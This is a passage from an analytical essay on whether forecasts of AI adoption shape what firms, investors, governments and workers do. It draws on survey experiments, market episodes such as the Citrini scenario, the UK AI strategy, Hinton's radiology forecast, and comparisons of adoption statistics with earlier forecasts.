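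Brüll and colleagues checked behaviour in two ways. In one, they offered advisers who had never heard of AI tools for tax work a link to a page about them. The official scores raised the share who clicked by 2.4 percentage points, from 81%. Clicking a link takes almost no effort, so it is only slightly better evidence than a survey answer.

They also matched the advisers to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and followed them from April to August 2025. The estimated effect of the scores on the share of offices advertising a job was a rise of 0.15 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Only 1.3% of offices advertised in those months, so the data cannot rule out a rise of up to half a point, more than a third of that share. The scores had not changed advisers' hiring plans, so this result does not show that advisers failed to act on their plans. Nobody has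 checked whether the extra 9.4% of advisers who planned to adopt AI did so.

The Italian experiment may provide more evidence. Its registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, describes a plan to survey some firms again a year later, including on whether they had adopted AI. Cullen and colleagues also hope to use tax and customs records to see whether informed firms bought more from companies that sell robots.

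### Who supplied the figure

Central banks, a government agency and university researchers supplied nearly all the information in these experiments, and none of them earned money when a firm bought AI. Consultancies do, but nobody seems to have tested whether firms give their forecasts less weight. The simplest test would show every firm the same adoption forecast and vary only the source named on it, which could be a central bank, a consultancy or a software vendor. Finance researchers have tried something similar with share forecasts and found that investors changed their expectations less when the analysts had used AI. Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025), in *Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance*, registered a further experiment with managers, which varies whether they learn how far workers in their sector accept AI but not who tells them.

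The experiments also gave firms measured figures about the present, and people may trust forecasts much less. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, showed people in the United States and Japan real expert forecasts of how many jobs generative AI would replace. Japanese respondents whose guess for the following year was one point below the experts' forecast raised it by only about 0.03 points. That is less than a tenth of the 0.35 weight that euro-area firms gave to the share of competitors investing in AI. With a weight of 0.03 and the euro-area slope of 0.57, pass-through would fall from about 0.2 to less than 0.02. The respondents were members of the public judging a forecast about jobs, and firms might give more weight to a forecast of adoption. Still, the result is a reason not to apply the 0.35 weight to every number a firm reads.

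The true figures were also not far from what firms believed, so these experiments don't justify applying a pass-through of 0.2 to much larger gaps. If a firm that expects 16% of its competitors to invest in AI read that 70% will, that calculation would turn the 54-point gap into an increase of almost 11 points in AI's share of its investment, more than doubling it. A sensible manager would put less weight on such a surprising number, and researchers who give respondents only accurate information cannot find out how much less.

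Finally, each firm in these experiments learned something that many of its competitors did not. A published forecast reaches the whole market at once, and its readers know that. A firm may then expect its competitors to react to the forecast, which would strengthen the competition channel. But if firms all try to hire the same few AI specialists, wages rise and some firms drop their plans. Neither effect can show up in a survey that informs a few thousand firms, so the pass-through of a published forecast could be higher or lower than the experiments suggest.

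## How investors, governments and workers act on AI forecasts

Investors read AI forecasts before they pay for data centres, ministers quote them in national strategies, and employees use them to guess whether their jobs will last. All of these people can affect how widely firms adopt AI without buying any themselves.

### The investment loop

Investors who believe a forecast of heavy AI use pay for data centres. More data centres make AI cheaper and easier to get, so more firms use it, even if they have never heard of the forecast. Their use then seems to confirm the forecast.

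Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they had raised the plan to between $720 billion and $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts this at nearly three times the level of two years earlier and adds that investors are still waiting to see when returns will begin.

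Forecasts of AI use are more likely to be self-fulfilling than forecasts of AI revenue. Suppose several companies expect customers to buy 100 units of computing at $10 each and build enough data centres to supply them, but customers want only 60 at that price. Running a finished data centre costs just $3 a unit, so the companies undercut each other to fill their machines, and at $5 customers buy all 100 units. The forecast of use was right, but revenue is $500 instead of the expected $1,000, and investors may never recover the cost of the buildings.

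In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 12 each year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, calculated in 1998 that it was doubling roughly once a year. Companies had laid far more optical fibre than they could sell, prices collapsed, and WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Later services used the cheap fibre. Surplus AI chips would be less useful later, because they become obsolete much faster than fibre.

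Sarma and colleagues at RAND, writing about forecasts of AI that could do most human work, accept up to a point that spending on this scale is strong evidence that AI will matter. The companies are, after all, risking their own money. But the paper warns that the largest investors are often the companies with the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other and are not independent evidence. It adds that companies may spend heavily without believing the forecasts, either because they fear what happens if a rival succeeds first or because they are very rich and have few other attractive investments of that size. Yet the paper also rates capital investment as a highly robust signal, on a scale that it says measures consistency and independence, which is hard to reconcile with its warning.

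Customers may simply want this much AI. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand in the October 2026 results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Fitzgerald's figures fit this. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion that month because suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it lacked customers.

Some of the demand for AI chips comes from inside the industry. In February 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to sell Meta up to $60 billion of AI chips, and the deal lets Meta buy as much as 10% of AMD for a penny a share, according to KELO (2026). Meta can therefore also get AMD stock through the deal, and that stock is worth more if investors believe forecasts of AI demand. Nobody has separated the spending that forecasts caused from the spending that customers' orders would have caused anyway.

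Gloomy forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that some investors hold AI shares as insurance. Suppose a share has a 99% chance of being worth $100 and a 1% chance of being worth $1,000 because AI has taken over much office work. On average the share is worth $109. An accountant who would lose their income if AI took over that work might sensibly pay more than $109, because the share would be worth most when they most needed the money. A forecast of mass unemployment could therefore raise the price of AI shares, and with it the money AI companies can raise, even if nobody becomes more hopeful about AI's benefits.

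Forecasters who invest on their predictions can lose money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and he founded a hedge fund of the same name. In July 2026 the fund sold its holdings of listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel after losses on AI-related stocks and pressure from the banks that had lent to it, according to Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026). Short-term losses can force an investor who borrows to back a forecast to sell long before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

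### The report that 95% of firms saw no return

Published claims about AI sometimes appear to move share prices within days. One was the claim in *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" on generative AI. The report came from Project NANDA, an MIT Media Lab group that develops ways for AI agents to work together.

Journalists turned this into the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, which the report's own chart contradicts. Of every 100 organisations, 60 looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20 tried one in a pilot and 5 put one into successful use. By that count, 15 of the 20 pilots failed (75%). The 95% also includes 40 organisations that never looked at such tools and 40 that looked but didn't run a pilot. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about 83% of pilots led to regular use.

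The numbers are also uncertain. The team interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed over 300 public projects. If the 5% came from the interviews alone, it would represent two or three organisations. The team counted a tool as a success if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and called its figures only "directionally accurate". Fortune (2025) gave different sample sizes in its 18 August coverage, with 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees.

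The next day the Nasdaq index fell 1.4%, its biggest drop in three weeks, while Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir fell 9.4% (Fortune, 2025). The MIT report was one possible cause. Another was that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the excitement about AI to the dotcom bubble a few days earlier. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, names both and also quotes an analyst who blamed long-running worries about high share prices.

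Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, makes the best case against giving the report much credit for the fall in share prices. The consultancy Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, but that finding had not hurt share prices. Kahn concludes that investors were looking for reasons to sell. If so, the size of the fall reflects how nervous they already were more than what they learned from the report. The fall was also brief. On 22 August the Nasdaq rose 1.9%, after the chair of the Federal Reserve hinted at lower interest rates.

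### A scenario from 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI agents take over so much office work that consumer spending collapses. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%.

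*AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.0% on Monday and a fund that tracks software companies fell 4.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

Citrini's scenario explains only part of the drop in stocks, because a lot else happened. President Trump had raised a worldwide tariff from 10% to 15% over the weekend, and Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws in software. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, explained the day's trading by these events and a snowstorm that grounded flights, and did not mention Citrini. IBM fell 13%, its worst day in more than 25 years, after Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise a programming language that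 runs on IBM computers (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). That was product news unrelated to the scenario.

The selling began before the scenario was published. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, describes investors selling shares in companies they expected AI to hurt on 12 February, when the S&P 500 fell 1.6%. The timing on the Monday after publication also fits poorly with the scenario as the cause. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at a brokerage, was surprised that the market opened flat and even rose briefly that day, although the scenario had been public since Sunday.

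The best evidence that the scenario affected share prices is which companies fell. The scenario predicted that payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard would suffer because AI agents that shop for people would avoid card fees. On the Monday, American Express fell 7.2% and the credit card lender Capital One fell 8.8%. A new security tool does not explain those falls. The tariff might explain some of them, since it raises prices for shoppers, but on most days a tariff would not hit a card company harder than Nike, which fell 3.6%.

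The S&P 500 regained 0.8% on Tuesday, according to the financial journalist Osipov. Reuters (2026) reported that the recovery was led by software companies whose partnerships Anthropic had announced. Software shares were still down 23% for the year. Later that week the trading firm Citadel Securities used current economic data to argue against the scenario, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

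### What a few days of share prices can show

Economists study such episodes by estimating how much of a share's movement the overall market does not explain. If American Express usually moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, it should have lost 1.2% on that Monday, when the market fell 1%. It lost 7.2%, and the extra six-point loss is its "abnormal return". This method removes the effect of the general fall, but it cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive on the same day.

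Other news makes it hard to isolate a forecast's effect on share prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that companies which maintain older computer systems had an abnormal return of about −6.4% over the three days around 24 February, a result it treats as exploratory. Those days include the Monday of Citrini's scenario, the tariff and IBM's fall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that futures linked to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic 1.8% around the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It presents this as an interpretation of a pattern, not proof of cause. Averaging over many events helps, because unrelated news should roughly cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does this with a series of AI model releases, but the method can't be used for Citrini's scenario, which appeared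 once.

Even a clean result would be evidence only about investors' beliefs about profits. A fall in share prices affects adoption only if it changes what companies do. The four largest builders of data centres raised their spending plans between January and July 2026, despite the February fall, so the scenario did not visibly slow them. It gave them little reason to slow down, since it assumed that AI would work extremely well.

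For software companies, the effect could run the other way. Lower share prices make it harder for them to raise money and may lead them to cut staff, which would bring about a little of what Citrini imagined. Shares in firms that lend to software companies were falling that week too. But software shares had begun falling weeks earlier, for several reasons, and that fall would put the same pressure on these companies without the scenario.

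### A figure in a national strategy

Governments quote forecasts to explain their spending. In its AI Sector Deal of April 2018, the British government wrote, "By one estimate, AI could add £232 billion to the UK economy by 2030".

PwC published the estimate in June 2017 alongside *Sizing the Prize*. It calculated that AI could make British output up to 10.3% higher in 2030. The Sector Deal presented the figure as "one estimate" with a footnote, and left out both the assumptions about adoption behind it and the fact that PwC sells AI advice.

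The deal promised up to £0.95 billion of support, £603 million of it new money, and about 1,000 government-funded places for doctoral students by 2025. But the government had already announced an independent review of the AI industry and new funding for research on robotics and AI in March 2017, three months before PwC published its figure. The review came out that October and cited another estimate, from Accenture, that AI could add £630 billion by 2035. The order of events suggests that officials looked for estimates to support a policy they already favoured. That is close to what MacKenzie calls an empty gloss, although a big number may still have helped ministers win money from the Treasury.

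Justifying spending with an estimate of the potential gain is also an arithmetic error, because the return depends on how much extra adoption the spending produces. If full adoption would bring a gain of £232 billion, and a £1 billion programme raises adoption by one percentage point, the programme is worth about £2.3 billion. That might still be a good return, but the Sector Deal did not include this calculation.

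In January 2025 the British government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". The government converted this into an average of £47 billion a year over a decade, then set a target of expanding publicly controlled computing power twentyfold by 2030. These figures are so high because they assume full adoption, not because of a commercial sponsor, since the IMF doesn't sell AI. Governments choose such figures because they want to sound ambitious. Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of AI's economic impact as a signal with "low" robustness.

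### Cutting staff in advance

Some employers have acted on forecasts of AI's abilities before AI could do the work. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025 and reported the results in the *Harvard Business Review* the next month. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made low to moderate staff cuts, 21% had made large cuts, and another 29% were hiring fewer people than usual. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

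If the executives described their reasons accurately, these are the clearest self-fulfilling forecasts of AI's impact. The managers who planned to hire less after watching a video about displacement responded in the same direction.

Many people doubt that AI is the real reason for the layoffs companies blame on it. In March 2026 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies and so has a reason to dispute that AI destroys jobs, called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that had far too many staff, according to Fortune. The research firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that blaming AI for layoffs makes an executive sound more forward-looking to investors than admitting to weak sales or overhiring. It also said that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, which it generally was not. Announced cuts also looked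 small beside the publicity. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers blamed on AI, out of some 1.2 million. Challapally and colleagues also found few layoffs from generative AI.

The low count is inconclusive because it misses employers who quietly leave posts empty. The survey may overcount, because executives asked about cuts "in anticipation of AI" can easily include cuts that also had other causes.

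Researchers could use records of individual firms to test whether employers are cutting jobs in anticipation of AI or using it as an excuse. If they are anticipating AI, they should cut the jobs whose tasks AI is expected to do, even when business is good. If AI is an excuse, the cuts should follow falling sales or earlier over-hiring, and affect other jobs just as much. Even in that case, forecasts could matter. They would not cause the cuts, but they would make them easier to defend, and some managers might otherwise have put them off.

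Brüll and colleagues found that German tax advisers who learned that computers could already do all of a clerk's core tasks kept their staffing plans but planned more training. They also expected their staff to take on new work, such as checking that AI systems complied with the law. They expected higher profits but hardly changed their wage plans.

### How workers respond

Workers read much the same forecasts as their employers. In February 2026 the AI executive Matt Shumer published an essay that compared the moment to the weeks before the Covid-19 pandemic and told office workers to be afraid. The essay drew 85 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026). Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before such AI exists.

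In an experiment, Philipp Lergetporer, Katharina Wedel and Katharina Werner (2023) asked a representative sample of Germans how much of their occupation machines could do, then told a random subset the official score. People had guessed too low, especially in the occupations with the highest scores. Those who learned the score worried more about their future at work. Among people in highly automatable occupations, learning it also raised willingness to take further training by about five percentage points, which substantially narrowed the gap with workers in less automatable jobs.

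Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh (2022) found a different response in the United States. In their survey, workers who feared automation more were also more likely to say they wanted to retrain, join a union or pay higher taxes for redistribution. But when the researchers gave randomly chosen workers information about automation, support for redistribution rose while plans to retrain hardly changed, according to a summary by Brüll and colleagues. Fear of automation therefore probably did not cause the interest in retraining seen in the survey. Perhaps people who worry about automation also tend to plan ahead.

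The two responses could affect adoption differently. A clerk who retrains as an adviser makes the forecast less true for themselves by keeping a job, but also makes it easier for the firm to automate the clerk's work. A worker who votes for higher taxes on automation, or joins a union that resists it, could slow adoption for everyone. Which response prevails may depend on the training available, and Germany has an unusually large vocational training system. Both experiments measured intentions, and people can easily say they will retrain without doing so.

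### Hinton and the radiologists

The most famous forecast about a single profession concerned radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He considered it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. His advice gave the forecast a clear way to influence its own outcome.

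Medical schools did not take the advice. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

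AI did get good at parts of the job. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. But a study of hospitals in Vancouver, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors. Hospitals also order more scans when scans become quicker, so faster reading doesn't necessarily reduce demand for radiologists.

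Hinton's forecast, or at least the idea behind it, reached medical students. In a 2019 survey of 322 Canadian medical students, about two thirds thought AI would reduce the demand for radiologists. One in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. In a British survey a year later, 49% of students said AI made them less likely to choose radiology. Neither survey shows that Hinton in particular put students off, since many people were saying similar things.

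Medical students' doubts about radiology had little effect on how many radiologists the United States trained, because that number depends more on training places than on applicants. Congress has capped most federal funding for hospital training since 1997. American radiology programmes had struggled to fill their places in the years just before Hinton spoke, when jobs were scarce, but filled nearly all of them in the years after. As long as there are more willing applicants than places, others replace the students a forecast scares away. In King and Mertens's terms, the outcome was not sensitive to the forecast, however many people believed it.

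If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton urged, his forecast might have come closer to the truth. Radiologists in America train for about five years after medical school, so the supply of new ones would have fallen from 2021. Hospitals short of radiologists would have had to rely on AI sooner, whether or not it was ready.

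## AI forecasts compared with what happened

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was easy to check because American training programmes count their places and hospitals count their vacancies. Forecasts of AI adoption are harder to check because the share of firms that use AI ranges from about a fifth to nine tenths across surveys from 2025 and 2026.

### How many firms use AI

In spring 2025 the Bank of Italy found that about 27% of Italian firms used AI, according to Cullen and colleagues, who also cite European Union statistics that give 8.2%. Part of the gap arises because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, measured the 8.2% in 2024 (ANSA, *13.5% of EU companies use AI, up 5.5%*, 2025). Its 2025 figure for Italy was 16.4%, according to *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary by the telecommunications company Gruppo TIM. Using the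 later figure removes a little under half of the gap.

Firm size and question wording probably explain most of the remaining difference. The Bank of Italy surveys firms with at least 20 employees and Eurostat those with at least 10, and bigger firms use AI more. The Bank also let firms describe their AI use as experimental, limited or extensive, and most users chose one of the first two. A firm where two people are trying out a chatbot can tick "experimental", but might say no if asked simply whether it uses AI. About 900 of the 3,983 firms skipped the questions. If firms without AI skipped them more often, 27% is too high.

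The two surveys agree much more closely on growth than on the share of firms using AI. Between 2024 and 2025, Eurostat's figure for Italy doubled, and the Bank of Italy's rose from about 14% to 28% (Cullen and colleagues give both 27% and 28% for 2025). Both surveys would have supported a forecast that Italian AI use would double in a year, but only one would have supported a forecast that a quarter of firms would use AI.

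*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, adds a third official figure, from the European Central Bank's survey of December 2025. About 70% of euro-area firms reported at least some use of AI, but only 7% called their use significant. Italy's share of firms using AI was among the lowest, at under 65%, though still several times Eurostat's 16.4% for the same year.

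American figures depend just as much on the question. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau switched from asking about AI "in producing goods or services" to asking about AI in any business function (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The rate jumped to between 17% and 18%, though firms can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks. It has since risen to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that reprints the Bureau's results.

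In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to change the wording again, this time to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after, so the new name seems to have confused few firms.

The measured adoption rate also depends on whether a survey counts firms or workers. Suppose a town has nine shops with ten workers each and a factory with 210, and only the factory uses AI. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 70% of its workers have an employer that does. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI. In the other two, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers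 were at firms that used AI, according to senior executives.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows that weighting the Census survey by employment raises its figure from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures. Allen suggests that the Census sample contains fewer large firms, that its respondents may report only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

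Payment records avoid that pressure but can still mismeasure adoption. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, a platform companies use to manage spending, and covers Ramp's customers rather than all businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds that Ramp's data omit free tools, and that a firm may pay for subscriptions nobody uses.

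The highest figure comes from McKinsey's yearly survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked for companies with revenue above $1 billion, which are a tiny fraction of all firms.

| Survey | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Latest result |
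|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | EU firms with 10 or more employees | Use of AI technologies | 20% (2025) |
| US Census Bureau | American businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |
| Ramp | Customers of an American spending platform | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| European Central Bank | Firms in 12 euro-area countries | Any use, including experiments | About 70% (December 2025) |
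| Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | American executives, weighted by their firms' employment | Use by the firm | 78% (November 2025) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% (June 2026) |

These differences determine whether some forecasts have come true. In 2023 Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs expected AI to start raising productivity growth once about half of businesses had adopted it. American businesses have passed that point by Ramp's count but are halfway to it by the Census Bureau's.

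### Capability and company revenue

Forecasts of what AI systems can do are easier to score, because a test result is a single number. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated the results the most. AI experts came closer but were still too low.

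One example is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024 the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem such as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by its AI agents. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

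Revenue also beat expectations. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, which he now thinks may be too high.

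Company leaders were mostly the only group that expected too much, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Other reviewers found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result 72.6%. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 points above the forecast. Todd's review covers longer-range forecasts, including some made before it was clear that progress had sped up, and it relies partly on his own choice of which statements to score. But the forecasts for these three tests also underestimated AI, as those in Todd's review did.

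The State of AI Report, Benaich's yearly review, is unusual among forecasts in publishing its misses. It grades 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Benaich invests in AI companies and his team grades its own predictions, so the count of wrong ones is more convincing than the count of right ones.

The company leaders may have come closest because they knew more, because they could bring about what they predicted, or both. They decide how much to spend on training, which skills to train for and how large a sales force to hire. When a leader predicts that AI will soon do most of a programmer's work, the prediction also signals the company's goal to staff and investors, much as the chipmakers' roadmaps did. Superforecasters had no such influence over revenue, and customers spent more than they forecast.

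### Adoption

Analyst firms and consultancies rarely forecast quantities that statistical offices measure. Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications will contain AI agents by the end of 2026, but Eurostat and the Census Bureau count firms, not applications. Anyone checking the forecast will also have to decide which assistants count as agents. PwC's and McKinsey's large estimates of AI's impact assumed adoption rather than forecasting it.

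The best dated forecasts to compare with official statistics come from firms. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI now and whether they expect to within six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to, and Allen reports that adoption was in line with that by the end of June. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and the Bureau's surveys from mid-May to the end of July 2026 found that between 20.6% and 21.8% were. In spring 2026, no more than 23% expected to be using it by the autumn, and by 1 November 25% were.

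These forecasts were far more accurate than the long-range ones, partly because they looked only six months ahead and partly because firms were predicting their own purchases, which they could then make. A sharper test will come in Italy, where 56% of the firms in the Bank of Italy's survey intend to use AI by 2027, twice the share that used it in 2025.

Todd reports that most members of an expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The forecast was only 1.7 percentage points too low, but the outcome was more than 40% above it.

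### Productivity and jobs

AI's economic effects have so far been small. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, it would add less than 4% to their output in a 40-hour week.

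Surveys of workers are more positive. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Yet only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, even though more of the organisations had moved past pilots. McKinsey sells help with AI, so it had little reason to understate the gains. Some of the time workers save may go into checking AI's output or doing work that brings in no money. About a fifth of respondents said the running costs of AI had limited their use of it.

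In the euro area, Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in average productivity between firms that use AI and firms that don't, except in information technology and research, where users were more likely to report gains. This comparison is weak evidence either way. Productive firms may adopt AI sooner, which would overstate its benefits, and struggling firms may adopt it to cut costs, which would understate them.

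Employment has changed just as little. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their staff numbers over the previous six months, and 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Tabarrok compares these answers with those to the same question two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI and 94.6% reported no change.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents thought AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later only about half that share reported a reduction, and 39% now expect one in the coming year. The two surveys may have had different respondents, but the 2025 respondents overestimated job losses, whereas forecasters underestimated AI's test scores. If forecasts of job losses lead some employers to hire less, as the experiment with managers suggests, that effect has not been strong enough to make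 the respondents' forecasts come true.

The executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also expected much larger effects in the future. On average, they predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

A gain of 1.4% over three years is just under 0.5% a year, about seven times the pace implied by Acemoglu's ten-year estimate and about a third of the boost Goldman's economists expected after widespread adoption. Nobody can yet say which of these estimates was closest, because a small effect by 2026 fits Acemoglu's but also fits Goldman's if adoption is still well below half.

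Todd notes that he and most forecasters had expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. They were right about that but greatly underestimated what AI could do. This suggests that they either misjudged only AI's abilities or also overestimated how quickly ability turns into output, so that the two errors cancelled out.

### Earlier technologies

Consultancies have also forecast large economic effects from other technologies. In 2015 McKinsey estimated that the internet of things, the network of machines and household objects with sensors and internet connections, could have an economic impact of $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. It built the total from a long list of possible uses, as it did for generative AI in 2023.

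McKinsey later checked this estimate and found that the internet of things had produced $1.6 trillion of value in 2020, according to *Five predictions for 2025, revisited* (2025), an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk. In 2021 McKinsey lowered the range for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion, which cut the top figure by more than 40%. Reports published in 2025 still quoted the original range as current, so the correction seems to have spread less widely than the forecast.

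PwC's forecasts for the sharing economy (services such as home rental through Airbnb) followed a similar pattern. In 2014 it expected British revenue of about £9 billion by 2025. In 2024 it put revenue at £7 billion and forecast £140 billion by 2033, which would require growth of about 40% a year.

Like generative AI now, the internet of things had a famous consultancy's estimate and vendors with products to sell. The forecast had a decade to influence buyers, but the value did not come close to it. Part of the reason is that a forecast can lead a factory to buy sensors but has no effect on whether they save money. A factory that finds no savings will not buy more, whatever the forecast, and neighbouring factories will hear about it.

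A forecast that misses may still have had an effect, as the hypothetical proportional market showed. McKinsey's estimate may have added billions to spending on sensors and still been far too high. But the case shows that a prestigious forecast isn't enough to produce the outcome it predicts. The smartphone, which Gartner's analysts apparently underrated, suggests that a favorable forecast isn't necessary either.

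The article's five examples can't show how often consultancies get forecasts wrong, because a journalist picked them and missed forecasts make better stories than accurate ones. A fair test would take every forecast that one firm published in one year, before anyone knew the results. The five forecasts also weren't all too high. In 2016 Boston Consulting Group forecast that banks' payment revenue would grow by about 6% a year and reach $2.1 trillion by 2026, but growth averaged 8.8% and revenue had reached $1.9 trillion by 2024.

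### Telling influence from foresight

The scores alone cannot separate a forecast that informed people from one that moved them. Three kinds of comparison could.

If a forecast influences adoption, adoption should change only after the forecast appears. PwC published its $15.7 trillion estimate of AI's economic impact in 2017, and McKinsey published its $13 trillion estimate in 2018. But the share of EU firms using AI was 7.65% in 2021 and 8.06% in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), which draws on Eurostat. The share rose to 13.48% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI easy for offices to try. In the Bank of Italy's figures, adoption similarly rose by one percentage point between 2018 and 2020 and by 14 points between 2024 and 2025.

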